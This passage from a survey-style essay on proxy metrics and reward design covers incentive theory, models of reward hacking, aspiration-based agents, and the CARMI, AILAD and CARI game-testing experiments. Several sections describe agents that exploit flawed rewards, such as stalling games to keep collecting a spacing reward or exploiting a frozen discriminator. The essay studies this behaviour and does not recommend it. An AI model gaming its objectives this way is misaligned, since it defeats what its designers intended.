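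The fixed wage works under the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and don't mind how they divide it. A reinforcement-learning agent that starts from scratch has no such tendency. If two behaviours earn the same reward, training doesn't favour the better one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise argues that an incentive has no effect on an AI assistant unless it enters the assistant's decision problem, however well someone describes it.

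Other parts of the theory carry over more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing competing attractions, so rules can replace bonuses when performance is hard to measure. A game designer can likewise forbid an action instead of trying to reward all the alternatives. Work on one task can also help with another. If preparing pupils for a test makes it easier to teach them to think, rewarding test scores does less harm and may do good. Where tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable ones to one worker and the others to another.

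Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. An agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluator sees only K of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 gives the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the evaluation. The rest follows what the designer really wants, which the agent has partly absorbed. If wᵢ is the true importance of dimension i and rᵢ its weight in the reward, the distortion index is

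Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a measured dimension, and 1 − λ for an unmeasured one.

Unmeasured dimensions always have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that they never get more effort than they should and normally get less. In the budget example, with the first two activities measured, all weights equal to 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent chooses (5.33, 5.33, 1.33), worth 5.77. As λ approaches 1, the third activity's share approaches zero and the value falls to 4.90. An agent that gives some weight to the true objective therefore loses little from an incomplete list of metrics, but an agent trained purely on the metrics has λ = 1.

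Wang and Huang also argue that the gap widens as agents get more tools, because tools interact in pairs. If every pair matters, five tools create at least 15 dimensions of quality and twenty create at least 210. An evaluator with two checks per tool could cover 10 of the 15 but only 40 of the 210. The same arithmetic would apply to a game that keeps adding units and abilities. Wang and Huang acknowledge that unmeasured qualities suffer less when they improve along with measured ones, and leave experiments to future work.

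Their treatment of overall scores is less convincing. They count a single score for the whole performance as one dimension and conclude that it leaves nearly everything uncontrolled. But the sum √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ is also a single number, and maximising it gives the best possible split. A score's usefulness depends on what goes into it, which counting its outputs doesn't reveal.

### Proxies that cover everything, but badly

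A list of metrics can be unsafe even if it mentions everything that matters. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy can also respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such proxies can be catastrophic too.

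The budget example is a mild case. The proxy 1.01x₁ + x₂ + x₃ rises with all three amounts and weights them almost equally. But because it has no diminishing returns, an agent maximising it puts all 12 units into the first activity, for a true value of 3.46. The proxy that ignored x₃ but had the right shape for the other two terms gave 4.90.

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that agree with people about most states of the world. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. A proxy can match the first three ratings and give the crash a 1, and a strong enough optimiser will then choose the crash. They prove that whenever people consider no state perfect, such a proxy can exist with an error about only one state. This worst-case result doesn't establish how often training would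 produce such a proxy.

A designer can also supply only a limited amount of information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how many bits a proxy carries about the designer's true preferences. In complex environments that meet their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed score based on outcomes brings about a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large number of bits. They define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold that is no higher than what an untrained agent would achieve. Five targets, each rounded to one of a hundred values, carry at most about 33 bits, not counting the information in the choice of metrics.

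A reward for closeness to a target is also a score based on outcomes, so avoiding extremes of the metric doesn't by itself exempt it from this argument. However, a bounded video game is very different from the settings Marklund and colleagues have in mind, and they note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, are benign. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

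Maximising resource counts is particularly risky because resources in a strategy game are mostly a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that receives a large reward M for reaching its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for being at a stepping stone on the way, an agent that maximises average reward stays there permanently. With a target for total resources, the agent would have no reason to keep gathering after reaching the target, but it would still have no reason to go on and win.

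There is less theory about combining several imperfect metrics. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the effect of maximising a metric can depend heavily on how its error relates to the true goal. It suggests that combining metrics might average out some of the error, but leaves this to future work.

### Steering towards a set of acceptable totals

In the non-maximising approach of Dima and colleagues, the user gives the agent an aspiration set, a convex region of acceptable values for the expected totals of d metrics. A shopping agent, for example, might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The algorithm never combines the metrics into one score, so the user doesn't have to set reward weights.

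In the ten-turn mining game, suppose the two metrics are ore and attacks, and the aspiration is 50 ore and two attacks. For d metrics, the algorithm first needs d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround the aspiration. The three used here are always mine (100 ore, no attacks), always raid (100 ore, ten attacks) and always idle (neither). On a graph of ore against attacks, they form the corners of a triangle. With more metrics, the shape is a simplex, the d-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. Every point inside is a weighted average of the corners, and the aspiration is 30% mining, 20% raiding and 50% idling.

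An agent could choose one of the three policies for the whole game with those probabilities, but that would be another version of all-or-nothing play. The algorithm instead makes a fresh decision on every turn:

1. It works out what the three reference policies would still achieve from the current state, and what they would achieve after each possible action. This gives a triangle of reachable totals for the state and for every action.
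2. It picks a free candidate, a₀, from all the actions by any method the designer likes. It also picks a candidate for each corner of the state's triangle, from the actions that can lead to totals between the aspiration and that corner.
3. It gives each candidate an aspiration of its own by shifting the current set, and shrinking it if necessary, until it fits inside that action's triangle.
4. It calculates probabilities for the candidates so that their aspirations, averaged with these probabilities, stay within the current one. Among the possible solutions, it chooses the one that makes a₀ most likely.
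5. It draws an action, carries it out and observes the next state. It then converts the action's aspiration into one for the new state by matching the corners of the two triangles, shrinking the set again if it doesn't fit.

On the first turn, the free candidate might be idling. The agent can still gather 50 ore and make two attacks in the remaining nine turns, so it idles with certainty. If the free candidate is raiding, the agent raids, and its aspiration for the rest of the game becomes 40 ore and one attack. The other candidates matter when the free one would miss the aspiration. Suppose only ore counts, one turn is left and the agent still needs 5 ore on average. Idling yields 0 ore and mining yields 10, so the agent does each with probability one half.

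Random outcomes don't change the expected total. If mining fails one time in ten and the agent tries it on the first turn, its aspiration for the remaining nine turns is 41 ore whether or not the attempt succeeded. Its expected total is then 51 ore after a success and 41 after a failure, which average 50 when weighted by their probabilities.

Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm meets any feasible aspiration in expectation, given suitable reference policies. They find these policies by trying one after another until the policies' totals surround a point in the aspiration set. Their experiments suggest that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of metrics, d. If the totals lay in random directions around that point, the search would take 2d + 1 attempts on average, or 11 for five metrics.

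The guarantee requires a model of the environment with known probabilities, a finite number of states and no way to return to a state after leaving it. The agent must also see the whole state. Including the turn count in the state satisfies the no-return condition, but the fog of war and the enormous number of states in StarCraft II make an exact solution infeasible. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference policies by trial and error instead, and report encouraging preliminary results for a single metric.

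### Choosing among acceptable behaviours

The designer can use the free candidate to express preferences that the metrics leave out. For example, the agent can prefer actions that keep the variance of the totals low. In a simple version, the agent favours actions whose aspirations stay close to the current one, considering only the next step. A more thorough version calculates the variance over the rest of the episode, which requires knowing how the agent will act later.

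A rule meant to produce moderate behaviour can cause long idle periods if it looks only one step ahead. Suppose the agent always prefers the action that changes its ore stock least. With a target of 50 ore in ten turns, it idles for the first five turns and then has to work on every one of the last five.

Dima and colleagues also propose staying close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the expected logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the default policy's. This looks like the best of their criteria for a game tester meant to play like a person, but learning a default policy from people normally requires the full records that studios tend to lack.

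Another criterion is a low disordering potential, which is the highest entropy of future states that the agent could cause. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings after a fault. With nine turns left in the mining game and three actions that each lead to a different state, the potential is 9 ln 3, or about 9.9. If the agent gives up its weapons and can never raid again, the potential drops to 9 ln 2, or about 6.2. Giving up options may be a sensible precaution for a robot, but human players of strategy games build armies to have more options, so a test agent with this preference would probably not play like them.

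These criteria are all incomplete descriptions of good behaviour too, so an agent that optimised them fully could also exploit them. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend choosing actions at random, with probability proportional to exp(−β Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ(a)). Here gⱼ(a) is the score of action a on criterion j, where lower is better, αⱼ is that criterion's weight, and β sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. They reason that a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. The budget example partly supports this, because random splits did well on average, but some splits were worth only 2.

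### What more metrics cost

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues on practical grounds for diversified metrics in fields such as education, medicine and business. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education add nothing to it, and the school has a reason to cut them. Even a rough or biased measure of the missing subjects, such as the time spent on art classes, reduces that incentive.

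The same holds in the budget example. If the designer can measure the third activity only crudely and gives it 30% of the weight of the others, the agent maximises √x₁ + √x₂ + 0.3√x₃. It puts only 0.52 into the third activity, but the result still rises from 4.90 to 5.51 because the first units put into an activity add the most value.

Manheim also describes the drawbacks of adding metrics. More metrics take more data and money, and they make it harder for people to see what to concentrate on. The designer has to work out how someone could game each new metric and how to prevent it. Metrics that share a weakness add little protection. For example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on all the tests, and it uses up more teaching time.

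Using several checks helps much less when they share weaknesses. If each of five checks fails to detect an unintended strategy one time in five, and their failures are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same faulty log, they can all miss it one time in five. For a game agent, ore gathered, ore per minute and ore spent probably share most of their blind spots, while ore gathered and units lost share fewer.

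Manheim recommends imagining how people could game a metric before using it, and adding conditions to block the likely tricks, though this can go too far. Counting the hours a teacher spends in class discourages lesson planning, but prescribing the hours for every activity stops good teachers from choosing what works best. Similarly, a test agent with a target for every habit could no longer adapt to a new level as a player would. Manheim also suggests using metrics to set a standard or provide a limited incentive instead of maximising them, because failures often come from too much pressure on a measure. Manheim supports this advice with examples and argument, but no controlled comparisons.

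Manheim also suggests keeping some metrics secret. People gradually work out what earns rewards, so Manheim thinks secret metrics work best when the evaluator uses them once and then changes them. Held-out metrics do a similar job for a trained agent. The agent can't guess at a metric that never affects its reward, but the designer can leak the metric by using it to choose between agents. If a team trains fifty agents and keeps the one with the best held-out scores, it needs new held-out scores to find out how that agent really behaves.

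## Experiments that match the statistics of human players

Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues trained agents to reproduce the statistics of 25 human players in a video game, using five metrics in 2022 and seven in 2023. Both papers also recorded outcomes the agents were not rewarded for, such as how often they won. These outcomes give some idea of whether an agent that matches players on a few metrics also resembles them in other ways.

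### The game and its players

The game is a turn-based shooter inspired by Ubisoft's Mario + Rabbids. Three heroes fight up to seven enemies on a board of 20 by 20 cells, with cover to hide behind and portals that work as shortcuts. The agent or a person controls all three heroes, and hand-written rules control the enemies. Each turn, a hero can move, shoot once and stab once, but can't move after shooting. Each hero also has a special ability that needs two turns to recharge. One heals nearby allies, another makes their attacks do more damage for a turn, and the third raises a shield that blocks one attack. A side wins by destroying the other, and the game is a draw if neither side has won after ten turns. A turn can involve many decisions, each a choice among up to 1,258 actions, most of which are moves to a particular cell.

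The players learned the game from slides and a short video, then played ten levels in order, moving on whether they won or lost. The researchers trained CARMI on levels 2 to 8 and tested it on levels 9 and 10. The two test levels provide only 50 sets of human metrics, too few for precise comparisons.

CARMI's five metrics are the numbers of shots, stabs, empowered shots, heals and shields per turn. They measure what the heroes do, but not where they stand, how much damage they take or how long the game lasts. Because the metrics are rates, a five-turn game and a ten-turn game can match the same target.

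### Targets relative to other players

CARMI's targets are relative to the human players. If players on level l average μ_l on a metric, with standard deviation σ_l, the normalised value is

ψ_l(τ) = (ψ(τ) − μ_l) / σ_l.

Suppose players average 2 shots per turn on one level, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 3 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A target of 1 means 2.5 on the first level and 3.4 on the second. If the values follow a normal distribution, a target of −1.96 represents the 2.5% of players who shoot least.

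With a relative target, the designers can ask how many shots a player who shoots more than most would fire on a new level. An absolute target would tell them little, because the agent would fire that many shots if it could. Nobody has played the new level, so there is no μ_l or σ_l to convert the relative target into a number of shots. The agent has to judge how much shooting counts as a lot there from what it learned on seven other levels, so its number of shots is a prediction of what such a player would do.

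The normal distribution fits rare actions poorly. Players used an average of about 0.1 shields per turn on the training levels. If the standard deviation were also 0.1, a target 1.96 standard deviations below the mean would be about −0.1 shields per turn, which is impossible.

At the start of each training episode, the procedure draws a new target vector and gives it to the agent along with the state of the game. Some targets are harder than others; for example, shooting a lot takes more skill than shooting little. An automatic curriculum therefore favours targets on which the agent's results are changing fastest. Three copies of the game ran about 12,500 episodes each, which took 24 hours on one computer.

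### A reward that depends only on the ending

Let d_t be the distance between the target and the agent's normalised metrics after step t. At every step, CARMI's reward is the amount by which this distance has just fallen. On the last step, T, the training procedure also subtracts whatever distance is left. Over a whole episode the rewards add up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) − d_T = (d₀ − d_T) − d_T = d₀ − 2d_T.

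Every distance except the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these distances cancel, as in any telescoping sum. The target and the level fix the first distance, d₀, before the agent acts, so the agent can raise its total only by ending closer to the target.

For example, an agent whose distance goes from 3 to 2, up to 2.5 and then down to 1 receives rewards of 1, −0.5 and 1.5. It then loses 1 at the end, for a total of 1. An agent that goes straight from 3 to 1 and stays there for two more steps receives 2, 0 and 0, then loses 1 at the end, for the same total. Any two games that end with the same metrics earn the same total, which is the formal version of the ambiguity in the resource-gathering example.

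The total also does not depend on who wins. An agent that loses all its heroes on turn 6 with its rates exactly on target receives the highest possible return. Playing on could only move its rates away from the target.

The cancellation is exact only if a reward counts equally whenever it arrives. Most reinforcement-learning methods instead multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With CARMI's step rewards, the discounted total is

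d₀ − (1−γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + … + γ^{T−2}d_{T−1}) − 2γ^{T−1}d_T.

The middle term penalises every step spent away from the target, so the route now matters. In the ten-turn mining game with a target of 50 ore, let the distance be the number of 10-ore loads still missing. Without discounting, an agent earns 5 whether it works on the first five turns or the last five. With γ = 0.99, the early worker earns 4.90 and the late worker 4.66. Discounting favours gathering everything early and then standing still, an unintended strategy that a designer might worry about. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting and do not give a discount factor, so the size of this effect in CARMI is unknown.

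Cilan and Özgövde later used the same kind of step reward without the final subtraction and set γ to 0.99. Their agents reached most of their achievable targets early in the match and then held them. This fits the incentive, although ratios such as the share of points from coins can also settle early for other reasons.

A small change would remove the dependence on the route. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) analyses rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is a score for each state. If Φ is minus the distance to the target, each step gives a reward of d_{t−1} − γd_t, and the discounted total is d₀ − γ^T d_T. Both miners then receive a total of 5. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives the same result, in which only the start and end terms remain.

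Designers normally add such rewards to speed up learning of some other task, such as reaching an exit. The term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, or it could change that task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual solution, which is to set the potential to zero in every final state. CARMI has no other task, and its entire objective is in the leftover term. Setting the potential to zero would remove that objective, because the step rewards would add up to d₀ whatever the agent did.

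Rewards with the same total can still affect learning very differently. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with a limited view to cross a small grid to a goal. In one task, the agents had to pass through a single gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the shortest path sped up learning in this task. One based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. Neither potential changes which behaviour is best. In another 20 runs, the agents received a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, and none learned the task.

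That last result is also relevant to CARMI. Shots per turn rise when a hero fires and fall as quiet turns pass, so an agent rewarded only for approaching its target could keep collecting reward by repeatedly letting the rate drift away and then correcting it. CARMI, however, loses as much reward when the rate moves away from the target as it gains when the rate returns.

### What CARMI matched in 2022

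Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues chose human-like targets for the evaluation by sorting the players' normalised metrics into three clusters and drawing targets from each. Each cluster has an average and a covariance matrix, which records how the metrics vary together. If players who shoot more also use more empowered shots, targets with more shots tend to have more empowered shots too. The table gives averages over all clusters.

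| | Players, training levels | CARMI, training levels | Players, test levels | CARMI, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots per turn | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Stabs per turn | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Empowered shots per turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heals per turn | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shields per turn | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Games won | 88% | 68% | 95% | 74% |
| Games lost | 0% | 19% | 0% | 20% |
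| Games drawn | 11% | 12% | 4% | 4% |

CARMI's averages match the players' well, except for stabs on the test levels. Its win rates are about 20 percentage points too low, and almost all of the difference comes from games it lost, while the players lost almost none. CARMI attacked about as often as people did but was much more likely to lose its whole team, and none of its five metrics measured damage to the heroes. Adding metrics could plausibly help here if they cover defence.

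The win rates were more useful for comparing levels. Overall, both the players and CARMI won more often on the test levels than on the training levels. Both win rates rose in two clusters and fell in the third, from 87% to 75% for players and from 67% to 52% for CARMI. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues conclude that designers using CARMI would have correctly learned that the test levels were easier for all but the third cluster. The data are too limited to establish this, because the 95% confidence interval for the third cluster's players on the test levels runs from 50% to 100%, and random guesses would get all three directions right one time in eight.

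The researchers compared CARMI with an agent that received reward only for winning or losing. That agent won 33% of its games on each set of levels and drew most of the others. CARMI, which received no reward for winning, won twice as often, probably because shooting and stabbing at human rates usually destroys the enemies, whereas an agent that gets no feedback until the end of a game learns slowly. The win-only agent is therefore a weak baseline, and a better-trained one might have won more often than the players did.

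Agents can also match the players' averages without matching their mix of play-styles. To test this, the researchers compared agents with players on the joint distribution of all the metrics, meaning how often each combination occurs. On the training levels, CARMI was closer to the players than the win-only agent was, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 6.69 against 10.17. It lost this advantage on the test levels, where it scored 9.74 and the win-only agent 9.53. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, put CARMI slightly ahead on the test levels, at 0.78 against 0.80. CARI, an earlier agent trained with varying reward weights and described in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022), also scored 0.80. Fifty sets of metrics give only a rough picture of a five-dimensional distribution, but these results offer little evidence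 that CARMI reproduced human combinations of metrics on new levels.

### When targets don't fit together

If designers draw each metric's target independently, the targets can be impossible to meet together, because metrics depend on one another. Every empowered shot is also a shot, for instance, so there can never be more empowered shots than shots. Suppose players average 1.9 shots and 0.5 empowered shots per turn, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Independent draws will sometimes set the target for shots two standard deviations below average and the target for empowered shots two above. The agent then has to fire 0.9 shots per turn, 1.5 of them empowered, which is impossible. If the reward uses straight-line distance to the targets, the agent does best by firing 1.2 shots per turn and empowering all of them, which misses both targets.

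Other combinations are possible, but no person plays that way. Suppose half the players shoot a lot and rarely stab, while the other half stab a lot and rarely shoot. If the targets for shots and stabs were drawn independently, both would be high in a quarter of the games and both low in another quarter. An agent that met every target exactly would reproduce the human distributions of shots and of stabs, but half its games would be unlike any player's.

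Drawing targets from clusters of human data avoids many conflicts between them. Cilan and Özgövde, who had no human data, avoided one such conflict by hand. Three of their metrics are shares of the same score, so they drew targets for them that always add up to 1.

### A reward learned from the players' metrics

In 2023, Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues criticised CARMI's reward for treating metrics separately and ignoring the correlations between them. An agent could do well on some metrics and average on others and still collect much of the reward. Their alternative, Adversarial Imitation Learning on Aggregated Data (AILAD), replaces the fixed distance with a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the agent's metrics from the players'. The agent earns more reward when the discriminator rates its metrics as likely to have come from a player.

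Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The agent plays a game with a fresh set of random numbers as an extra input.
2. The training procedure reduces the game to seven metrics and stores them.
3. From time to time, the discriminator trains on the stored metrics and the players' metrics, to get better at telling them apart.
4. The agent trains on the reward that the current discriminator gives to its games.

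The random numbers let the agent play differently from one game to the next, but they have no assigned meaning. Designers who want a particular play-style, such as shooting a lot and rarely healing, therefore can't specify it with AILAD, though they can with CARMI.

If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a set of metrics came from a player, the reward for the episode is log D − log(1−D). AILAD builds D from a learned score f and the frequency π with which the agent has recently produced those metrics:

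D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π).

Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f)/π, so the reward is f − log π. If the discriminator learns perfectly, exp(f) equals p, the frequency of those metrics among players, and the reward becomes log(p/π). Suppose players produce some combination of metrics in 20% of their games. If the agent produces it in 5% of its games, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the agent produces it in 40%, the reward is log 0.5, or about −0.7. When the agent's frequencies match the players' exactly, every combination that players produce earns zero, so the agent gains nothing by favouring one over another.

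Using a discriminator addresses the problem of correlations. In the example of players who specialise in either shooting or stabbing, no player does a lot of both, so an ideal discriminator would heavily penalise an agent that does, even though each of the two values is common among players on its own. Likewise, it would detect an agent that gets six metrics right and the seventh badly wrong, whereas CARMI's distance limits the penalty for one bad metric.

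AILAD's reward still depends only on the seven metrics, so it can make the agent match them more closely but can't remove unintended behaviours that match all seven.

### How closely each agent matched the seven metrics

The seven metrics are shots, stabs, shields, heals and empowered shots, plus the shots and stabs the heroes suffer. The last two are meant to capture how defensively someone plays. The researchers trained both AILAD and a new CARMI on levels 2 to 9, with the same data and training time, and tested them on level 10. For each metric, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's distribution of values and the players'. This is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint, so identical distributions score 0.

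| Metric | CARMI, training levels | CARMI, test level | AILAD, training levels | AILAD, test level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Empowered shots | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Stabs | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Heals | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Shields | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Shots taken | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Stabs taken | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
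| Average | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

AILAD did better on every metric except stabs on the training levels, where the two agents tied. Shots account for more than two-fifths of its total advantage on those levels. Each row compares a single metric, except the bottom row, which averages them. The table therefore can't show whether AILAD reproduced the correlations between metrics, which was one of the main arguments for it. Repeating the 2022 paper's joint comparison would have tested that argument directly.

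The researchers also removed parts of AILAD to see what each contributed. Without the random inputs, the average divergence on the training levels rose from 0.25 to 0.30, and without training the discriminator in advance it rose to 0.32. When they trained the discriminator in advance and then never updated it, the average rose to 0.43, worse than the 0.33 of CARMI, which uses a simple distance as its reward. The frozen discriminator may have done worse because the agent could keep exploiting its flaws, which updates can correct.

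### Metrics that played no part in the reward

Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues also report eight held-out metrics for the same agents:

| Held-out metric | Players, training levels | CARMI, training levels | AILAD, training levels | Players, test level | CARMI, test level | AILAD, test level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between heroes | 4.7 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Distance to enemies | 8.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
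| Health the heroes lost | 31% | 72% | 55% | 39% | 73% | 70% |
| Health the enemies lost | 98% | 75% | 91% | 98% | 75% | 94% |
| Games won | 89% | 20% | 66% | 91% | 7% | 56% |
| Games lost | 0% | 22% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 9% |
| Games drawn | 11% | 58% | 24% | 9% | 63% | 35% |
| Length in turns | 6.5 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 9.0 |

On the training levels, AILAD was closer to the players than CARMI was on every held-out metric. Its heroes stood almost exactly as far apart as the players' heroes, although it had no reward for formation. On the new level, AILAD's advantage was smaller. Its heroes lost nearly as much health as CARMI's, and its games were almost as long. Its heroes also stood closer together than the players' did, while CARMI's stood farther apart.

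The researchers explain AILAD's advantage by the tighter constraint on its trained metrics, which leaves it less "liberty" to depart from human play elsewhere. The results on the training levels fit this explanation, since the agent that matched the seven metrics better also did better on the other eight. But there were only two agents, so any other difference between them could also explain this result.

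CARMI may instead have failed to learn its task. Its targets averaged out to the players' means on the training levels, 1.9 shots and 1.1 stabs, but it averaged only 1.2 shots and 0.8 stabs. An agent that attacks too little leaves more enemies alive and reaches the turn limit more often, which would account for many of its draws. Since CARMI missed its targets, its low win rate is not a clear example of an agent meeting them in an unintended way.

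AILAD's own results are better evidence of the freedom an agent still has after matching the metrics. It matched the players' averages for shots and stabs taken, 0.3 and 0.2, but its heroes lost 55% of their health, compared with 31% for the players' heroes. These averages are presumably per-turn rates, since they are about the same size as the 2022 per-turn rates. AILAD's games lasted 20% longer, which at the same rates would mean about 20% more hits, but its heroes lost 77% more health. Harder hits could explain the rest, and so could rounding, because two pairs of rates that round to 0.3 and 0.2 can differ in total by up to 50%. In either case, using seven metrics, including two chosen to describe defence, did not make the agent preserve its heroes' health as well as the players did.

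The formation results show how loosely an average can constrain behaviour. On the training levels, CARMI was also close to the players on heals (0.2 for both) and empowered shots (0.4 compared with 0.5). Two of the special abilities work on nearby allies, but using them at near-human rates did not keep CARMI's heroes together. They stood 7.9 cells apart on average, compared with 4.7 for the players.

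A closer match on the trained metrics also doesn't reliably mean a closer match on other measures. AILAD's average divergence on the test level was 0.52, much higher than CARMI's 0.33 on the training levels, yet AILAD was closer to the players' win rate, formation and distance from the enemies. Sample size may explain part of the gap in divergence, because small samples tend to inflate it and the test level has only 25 sets of human metrics, compared with 200 for the training levels.

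The six versions of AILAD with parts removed could provide a fairer test, because they all used the same seven metrics but differed in how closely they matched the players. If closer matching leaves less freedom elsewhere, the versions with lower divergences should also have more human-like formations, health losses and win rates. However, the paper reports these held-out metrics only for CARMI and the complete AILAD.

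AILAD and CARMI used the same seven metrics and differed in the form of the reward and in how each agent produces variety, so comparing them does not test the 2022 proposal to add metrics. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues again suggest adding more defensive metrics to raise AILAD's win rate to the players' level, but they did not try it.

### CARMI with five metrics and with seven

The only comparison between different numbers of metrics is the one between the two papers, and it goes against the proposal. With five metrics, CARMI won 68% of its games on the training levels. With seven, including two about defence, it won 20%. The players won 88% and 89%, so the gap grew from 20 points to 69, although the researchers had predicted that more metrics would narrow it. However, the papers differed in several other ways:

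| | CARMI in 2022 | CARMI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | 5 | 7 |
| Training levels | 2 to 8 | 2 to 9 |
| Test levels | 9 and 10 | 10 |
| Targets in training | Chosen by a curriculum | Normal distribution, with no mention of a curriculum |
| Targets when measuring wins | Drawn from player clusters | Drawn independently for each metric |
| Reward as described | A reward at every step, plus a final penalty | Minus the distance for the whole episode |
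| Wins on training levels | 68% | 20% |
| Wins on test levels | 74% | 7% |

The change in how the researchers drew targets could matter a great deal. In 2023, Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues note that CARMI needs a good way to choose its targets, usually based on expert knowledge or clustering. But they drew the target for each metric independently, which would sometimes have produced combinations that no player achieved or that the game doesn't allow. The 2023 results may therefore understate what CARMI can do with seven metrics and overstate AILAD's advantage.

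Independent targets don't obviously explain why CARMI shot too little, though. In the earlier example with empowered shots, the impossible combination makes the agent shoot more than it should, which would raise the average. Targets for taking hits could have had a different effect, because hits depend partly on what the enemies do, and an agent might have trouble taking the right number while also attacking at the right rate.

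The reward may also have changed. If the 2023 version of CARMI received all its reward at the end of the episode, behaviours would rank the same as in 2022, at least without discounting, but learning could have been much slower. The 2023 formula could equally be shorthand for the original reward. CARMI's 2023 results resemble those of the win-only agent in 2022, which also drew 58% of its games on the training levels and fired 0.9 shots per turn. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that CARMI had not finished learning.

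The fall from 68% to 20% could also be due to chance, since reinforcement learning can give quite different results from one training run to the next and neither paper reports repeated runs of CARMI. The two experiments differ in so many ways that the cause is not established. Running the 2022 agent on independently drawn targets and counting its wins would show how much the choice of targets mattered.

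## Experiments that compare weights, targets and limits

CARMI and AILAD learn from records of human players. Other researchers trained agents without such records and specified the behaviour they wanted with reward weights, target values or limits. Their results show how closely agents follow each kind of specification, and how much harder training can become as requirements are added.

### Reward weights as an input

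Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues trained CARI, the 2021 predecessor of CARMI, on a similar turn-based shooter with five enemies. CARI's reward has seven weights, for stabbing an enemy, hitting an enemy with a shot, hitting cover by mistake, blocking an attack with a shield, taking damage, the average distance between the heroes at the end of each turn, and winning. Before every game, the training procedure draws new weights from ranges the researchers chose. For example, the weight for a stab lies between −1 and 3, and the weight for a win between 0 and 20. The agent receives the weights as part of its input, so a single network can learn to play under all of them.

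For comparison, the researchers trained seven agents with fixed weights. One was rewarded only for winning, and the others had exaggerated styles, such as fighting at close range or keeping the team together. Each training run took 15 hours, so the seven agents took 105 hours and CARI took 15. The researchers then tested every style over 500 games. The table shows three of the seven styles.

| Style | Agent | Distance between heroes | Games won | Games drawn |
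|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the team together | Fixed weights | 3.0 | 44% | 38% |
| Keep the team together | CARI | 4.8 | 72% | 14% |
| Spread the team out | Fixed weights | 17.9 | 26% | 48% |
| Spread the team out | CARI | 16.6 | 41% | 39% |
| Win only | Fixed weights | 9.8 | 89% | 3% |
| Win only | CARI | 7.0 | 92% | 2% |

The many draws in the first and third rows look like an unintended strategy. The reward for spacing is given at the end of every turn until the game ends. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues think these two agents let games run to the turn limit to keep collecting it, even though this meant giving up the reward for a win.

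This explanation fits the agent that spreads out, because its weight on distance is positive. The agent that stays together has a negative weight on distance, so each extra turn should reduce its reward unless the researchers shifted the scale. It may draw for another reason, such as because a tightly packed team is slow to reach the last enemies.

CARI drew less often. The researchers attribute this to its training on many mixtures of the two rewards, through which it learned that it could collect both. It also kept its team farther apart, at 4.8 cells instead of 3.0, so it may have won more partly because it followed the instruction less strictly.

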